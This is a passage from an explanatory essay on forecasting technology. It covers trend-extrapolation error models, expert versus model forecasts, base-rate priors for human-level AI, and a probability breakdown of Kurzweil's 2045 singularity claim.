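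In their model, the price changes each year by the technology's usual percentage plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. Let σ be the typical size of a shock to the logarithm of the price, m the number of years of data behind the estimated rate, and τ the number of years ahead. In the simple version of the model, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the usual rate, which adds the same error for every year of the forecast. With 40 years of data, the expression in brackets is 5 + 25/40, or about 5.6, for a five-year forecast and 20 + 400/40, or 30, for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this expression, so it is about 2.3 times as large for the twenty-year forecast. The second term exceeds the first when the forecast covers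 more years than the data. With only five years of data, for example, the twenty-year figure would be 100 instead of 30.

The transistor series is the closest to Kurzweil's. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of a transistor halved about every 17 months, with a σ of 0.24. The simple version of the model understates forecast errors, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Allowing for this roughly doubles the variance of the errors.

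| Transistor price, with 40 years of data | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 12-fold | 22,000-fold |
| Typical error, simple version | a factor of 1.8 | a factor of 3.7 |
| Typical error, allowing for runs of good and bad years | a factor of 2.1 | a factor of 6 |

At this rate of progress, an error of a factor of six amounts to only three and a half years. If the rate does not change, a forecaster can therefore predict two decades ahead, to within a few years, when computing will reach a given price.

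The true uncertainty is larger. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies by looking at each whole series, including the years to be forecast. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they left out. In the 1950s, nobody could have known that nuclear power would become more expensive while the price of solar modules would fall about 2,330-fold by 2013. The forecasts also tended to be too optimistic beyond about eleven years, although there are few data at that range. The measured errors include the effects of trend changes in some of the series, but the formula assumes a constant underlying rate, and von Foerster's population forecast failed because a relationship that had held for centuries stopped holding.

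### Expert forecasts and trend models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend models with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future values and how likely each is. They chose six energy technologies for which both kinds of forecast were possible, made forecasts from various past years, and compared them with the costs observed in 2019. They used four models, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Some of the models extended costs over time, as Moore's law does. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

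The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. This fits earlier reviews, which found that experts are often seriously overconfident, according to *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021).

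This is good evidence for extending trends, but only for technologies that already work and have a price, as all six of these did. The comparison could not include a technology with a necessary part that no one had yet invented, and six technologies from one sector are a small sample. The comparison also does not support Kurzweil's view that specialists are habitual pessimists. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too optimistic for several decades, with estimates too low by a factor of about three.

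### Studies of long-range forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of past forecasts of whether and when a technology would arrive. They found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

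Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the predicted wait. By that rule, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 would succeed if human-level AI arrived between 2020 and 2038. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. They removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so their results do not cover forecasts as long as Kurzweil's.

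Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of these statements on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

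The two studies contradict each other less than these figures suggest. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the predicted date. Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist by 2020, so a forecast still counted as correct if the weapon arrived fifteen years early. A tested prototype anywhere in the world was enough. They also dropped statements that were too vague and turned cautious ones, such as "it is possible, if research succeeds", into plain predictions. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters missed.

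Their most useful finding is that scores differed between fields. The 38 statements about sensing, communication and other uses of information averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The worst category, which included laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, averaged 0.50. Albright's panel had found a similar gap in forecasts from 1967, and he suggested that the trends in computing and communication were already visible then. Kurzweil's record fits the same pattern, since his forecasts were much better on software than on medicine.

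In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) doubts that anyone can learn much from such studies. He looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a follow-up to Fye and colleagues' work. Many of the forecasts he found were too vague to grade. For example, a chess computer might or might not count as one of the "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" that were forecast in 1964 to exist by 2000. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and few had reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts.

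Muehlhauser also complains that most of these exercises offer no baseline for comparison. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care that got 13 of 18 predictions (72 per cent) right after thirty years, but guessing by coin flip would have got about nine right. Muehlhauser's objections make the percentages in this literature unreliable as measures of skill. They do less to weaken the contrast between information and physical technology, because Kott and Perconti had the same assessors grade both kinds of prediction by the same rule, although the physical predictions may have been bolder.

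### Where each method deserves weight

Solar power suits trend extrapolation because price records for solar modules go back to the 1950s, and manufacturers can make modules from several materials, so progress can continue if one material reaches a dead end. But the forecaster has to check which quantity the trend measures. The price of a module is only part of the price of solar electricity, and installation costs have fallen more slowly. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar output, but warned that output was less likely than cost to stay on an exponential trend. Their extrapolation had solar supplying 20 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of electricity, which is only part of energy consumption.

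The price trend in computing has the same advantages as the one in solar power. It is long and has continued across several kinds of hardware. The trend directly measures the price of a calculation, so it suits a forecast of that price in 2035. It is only an indirect measure of progress toward machines that match people, so forecasting when that will happen requires other evidence.

Fusion power shows how a fast trend can mislead. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, physicists achieved a thousands-fold improvement in the main measure of how close a hot plasma comes to producing more energy than it consumes. But the goal is affordable electricity, and no plant yet sells electricity from fusion. A reactor also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a system that breeds its own tritium fuel, and nobody has made either work at the scale of a power station. The trend in plasma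 performance did not measure progress on these components. An engineer who listed them in 1990 would have had a better idea of when fusion power would reach customers than someone who extended the curve.

Molecular nanotechnology has no record of past performance to extrapolate, so in Farmer and Lafond's formula m would be zero and the error infinite. Forecasters can only ask specialists which components are missing and whether those components would violate any known physical law. The answers can justify a low probability for the next few years but not a confident "never", as Rutherford's remark about atomic energy showed.

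AI falls between these cases. Records of the price of computing cover more than eighty years, but METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, so m is about 7. For a forecast three years ahead, the expression in the formula is 3 + 9/7, or 4.3. For one fourteen years ahead, it is 14 + 196/7, or 42, and two thirds of that comes from uncertainty about the rate. Recent trends in AI capabilities are therefore a fair guide to 2029 but a poor one to 2040. Present difficulties such as continual learning also matter less to a forecast for 2040 than to one for the next few years, because researchers have longer to solve them. A difficulty deserves more weight if no system has ever done the task than if systems do it unreliably, since engineers often improve reliability step by step.

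### An outside view of human-level AI

A forecaster can start without any opinion about current AI systems. AI research began in 1956 and has not produced human-level AI in seventy years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2).

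If each year is a trial, the chance of human-level AI in the next year is 1/72. The chance of twenty more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91,

or 78 per cent. That leaves 22 per cent for success within twenty years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains why this is too generous. Laplace's assumption gives the founders of the field a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is far too high for a very ambitious research project. Because the early estimates are so high, the estimate is still too high after seventy years without success.

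Davidson replaces the 50 per cent with a lower first-year chance drawn from comparable cases. He defines human-level AI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. One comparison is with ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, and he allows for the failures this list leaves out. Another is with well-known mathematical conjectures, each of which has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. He considers this the least relevant comparison, although it has the best data. He settles on a first-year chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

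In the simplest form of his model, a first-year chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table applies this to the seventy years up to 2026.

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance in the next year | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 22% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 11% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 2% |

The lower the initial estimate of the chance of reaching human-level AI in a given year, the less seventy years without it change that estimate. Someone who thought in 1956 that human-level AI would take centuries has learned little from its absence so far.

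Davidson also questions whether each calendar year should count as one trial. A year in which thousands of researchers work with enormous computers is a bigger attempt than a year in the 1950s. When he counts trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead, many more trials fall in the near future, and the probability rises by a factor of two to four. Combining the versions, he gives human-level AI an 8 per cent chance by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100, and considers anything from 1 to 18 per cent reasonable for 2036.

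In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's explanation of the model, one reader called the model useless because a "first trial" for human-level AI has no clear meaning. Davidson had anticipated this objection. He argues that the trials need not be real, because the model amounts to a spread of probabilities over the total effort required, and that a model with several successive steps gives similar answers after a few decades. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the choice of comparisons remains subjective, as he acknowledges, and it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

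Davidson's model deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become, and this is its larger limitation. It would give the same probability for 2026 whether the best program could barely play draughts or could do a week's research, so a forecaster has to add that evidence separately.

A forecaster can add recent evidence to a starting estimate by multiplying odds. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, in keeping with Davidson's figures, or odds of one to nine. The systems of 2026 can work alone for hours and write most of the code at the companies that build them. Suppose the chance of having such systems by now was 60 per cent if human-level AI is coming by 2040, and 5 per cent if it is not. The evidence is then twelve times as likely in the first case, so the odds become twelve to nine, or about 57 per cent.

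The answer depends heavily on the 5 per cent. Someone who thinks that machines could easily write code and still be decades away from doing everything else might put it at 20 per cent. The evidence would then be only three times as likely in the first case, and the probability would rise to 25 per cent. Much of the disagreement about human-level AI is about this number, and neither the price of computing nor the record of past failures can settle it.

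### Kurzweil's 2045 claim in four links

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 requires more than human-level AI. We can split it into four conditions, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. The probabilities are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

The first link is cheap computing. In the 2024 version of his claim, people expand their intelligence a millionfold, which takes about 10^20 calculations per second. Suppose this has to cost no more than $100,000 a person. If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, computing will be cheap enough in about 2041. If the forecast errors are like those Farmer and Lafond found for transistors, the chance of this happening by 2045 is about 86 per cent. Epoch AI measured slower improvement in individual chips, which would push the date to 2050 or later, so 70 per cent seems a fair estimate of the chance by 2045.

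The second link is human-level AI by 2040, for which the calculation above gives roughly 60 per cent. The third is feedback, in which AI systems then improve themselves fast enough to far exceed human ability within a few years. Estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of the threshold, so this link gets 50 per cent. The last link is the merger, in which people connect much of their neocortex to computers by 2045. No device comes close, and even a brilliant design would need tests on living people, so the table uses 5 per cent.

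Multiplying the four gives about 1 per cent. The next table changes one link at a time, leaving the others as they are.

| Link | Low, central and high probability | Chance of the whole claim, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap computing | 40%, 70%, 90% | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| Human-level AI by 2040 | 30%, 60%, 90% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| Feedback | 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.4% to 1.7% |
| Merger by 2045 | 0.5%, 5%, 30% | 0.1% to 6.3% |

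The estimate depends most on the merger, because even if the first three links were certain, the whole claim would have only a 5 per cent chance. Yet most of the argument over Kurzweil's forecast concerns the price of computing and the progress of AI. Evidence that superhuman AI could develop and test a brain interface in five years would support the 2045 date more than another decade of data on computing prices.

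An intelligence explosion by 2045 does not require the merger or a price that individuals can afford, so its probability depends only on the second and third links, human-level AI and the feedback. Together they give 30 per cent. Varying the probability of human-level AI over the same range gives estimates from 15 to 45 per cent, and varying that of the feedback gives 12 to 48, so the two matter about equally.

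Splitting a forecast in this way can also mislead. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each have only an 11 per cent chance together, so a critic can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps. Every step has to be necessary. If people could merge usefully with far less computing power, for example, the first step would not belong on the list. Each probability also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of a merger by 2045 would be far below 5 per cent in a world without advanced AI, and anyone who used that lower figure would be counting the absence of AI twice.

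### How far new evidence should move the forecast

The same multiplication of odds shows how much a new observation should change confidence in each link. The chances in the second and third columns are again illustrative, except for the 2 per cent, which comes from Farmer and Lafond's model.

| Observation | Chance if the link holds | Chance if it fails | Effect on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system sets a new record on a familiar test | 95% | 90% | human-level AI: 60% to 61% |
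| Human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2029 | 75% | 100% | human-level AI: 60% to 53% |
| Once AI does all the research, software progress keeps accelerating with fixed computing power | 60% | 10% | feedback: 50% to 86% |
| Computing per dollar less than doubles in four years | 2% | 30% | cheap computing: 70% to 13% |
| By 2032, a device exchanges signals with much of an animal's neocortex | 50% | 2% | merger: 5% to 57% |

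New records on familiar tests deserve little attention, because both sides expect them. By the end of 2029 we will know whether Kurzweil's date was right, but the result should have only a moderate effect on a forecast for 2040, because eleven years will remain. The last three observations would matter much more.

If seeing something would raise a probability, not seeing it must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. A working interface with much of an animal's brain would be a great surprise, and would raise the probability of the merger from 5 to 57 per cent. If 2032 passes without one, the probability falls only to about 2.6 per cent, since almost everybody expected that. A forecaster should write down these probabilities before the result is known, because it is easy to believe afterwards that the result was predictable.

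A small delay should change a long-range forecast only slightly. For example, the amount of computing a dollar buys might double only twice in four years when the trend predicted three doublings. In Farmer and Lafond's model, a result that low or lower happens about one time in seven even when the trend still holds. One slow product generation is therefore weak evidence that the trend has broken, but a shortfall that grows over several generations is strong evidence.

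The same evidence often reaches a forecaster more than once. Suppose METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is 1.6 times as likely if the feedback will sustain itself as if it will not. The factor is modest because progress should speed up either way as AI takes over more of the research. A forecaster who began at 50 per cent should move to 62 per cent. If the same forecaster then hears the AI Futures Project and a blogger argue for earlier dates based on that estimate, and multiplies the odds by 1.6 each time, the probability rises to 80 per cent without any new information. A separate measurement based on OpenAI's own data would justify a further increase.

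Sceptics can also count the same evidence twice. Laplace's rule and Davidson's model already include the seventy years without human-level AI, so a forecaster who starts from either should not lower the result again because predictions have failed for decades. Likewise, Davidson's version based on computing power already includes the growth of computing, so a forecaster who uses it cannot raise the probability again by citing Kurzweil's chart. Information that the first calculation left out would justify a second change, such as a new reason to think that the growth will stop.
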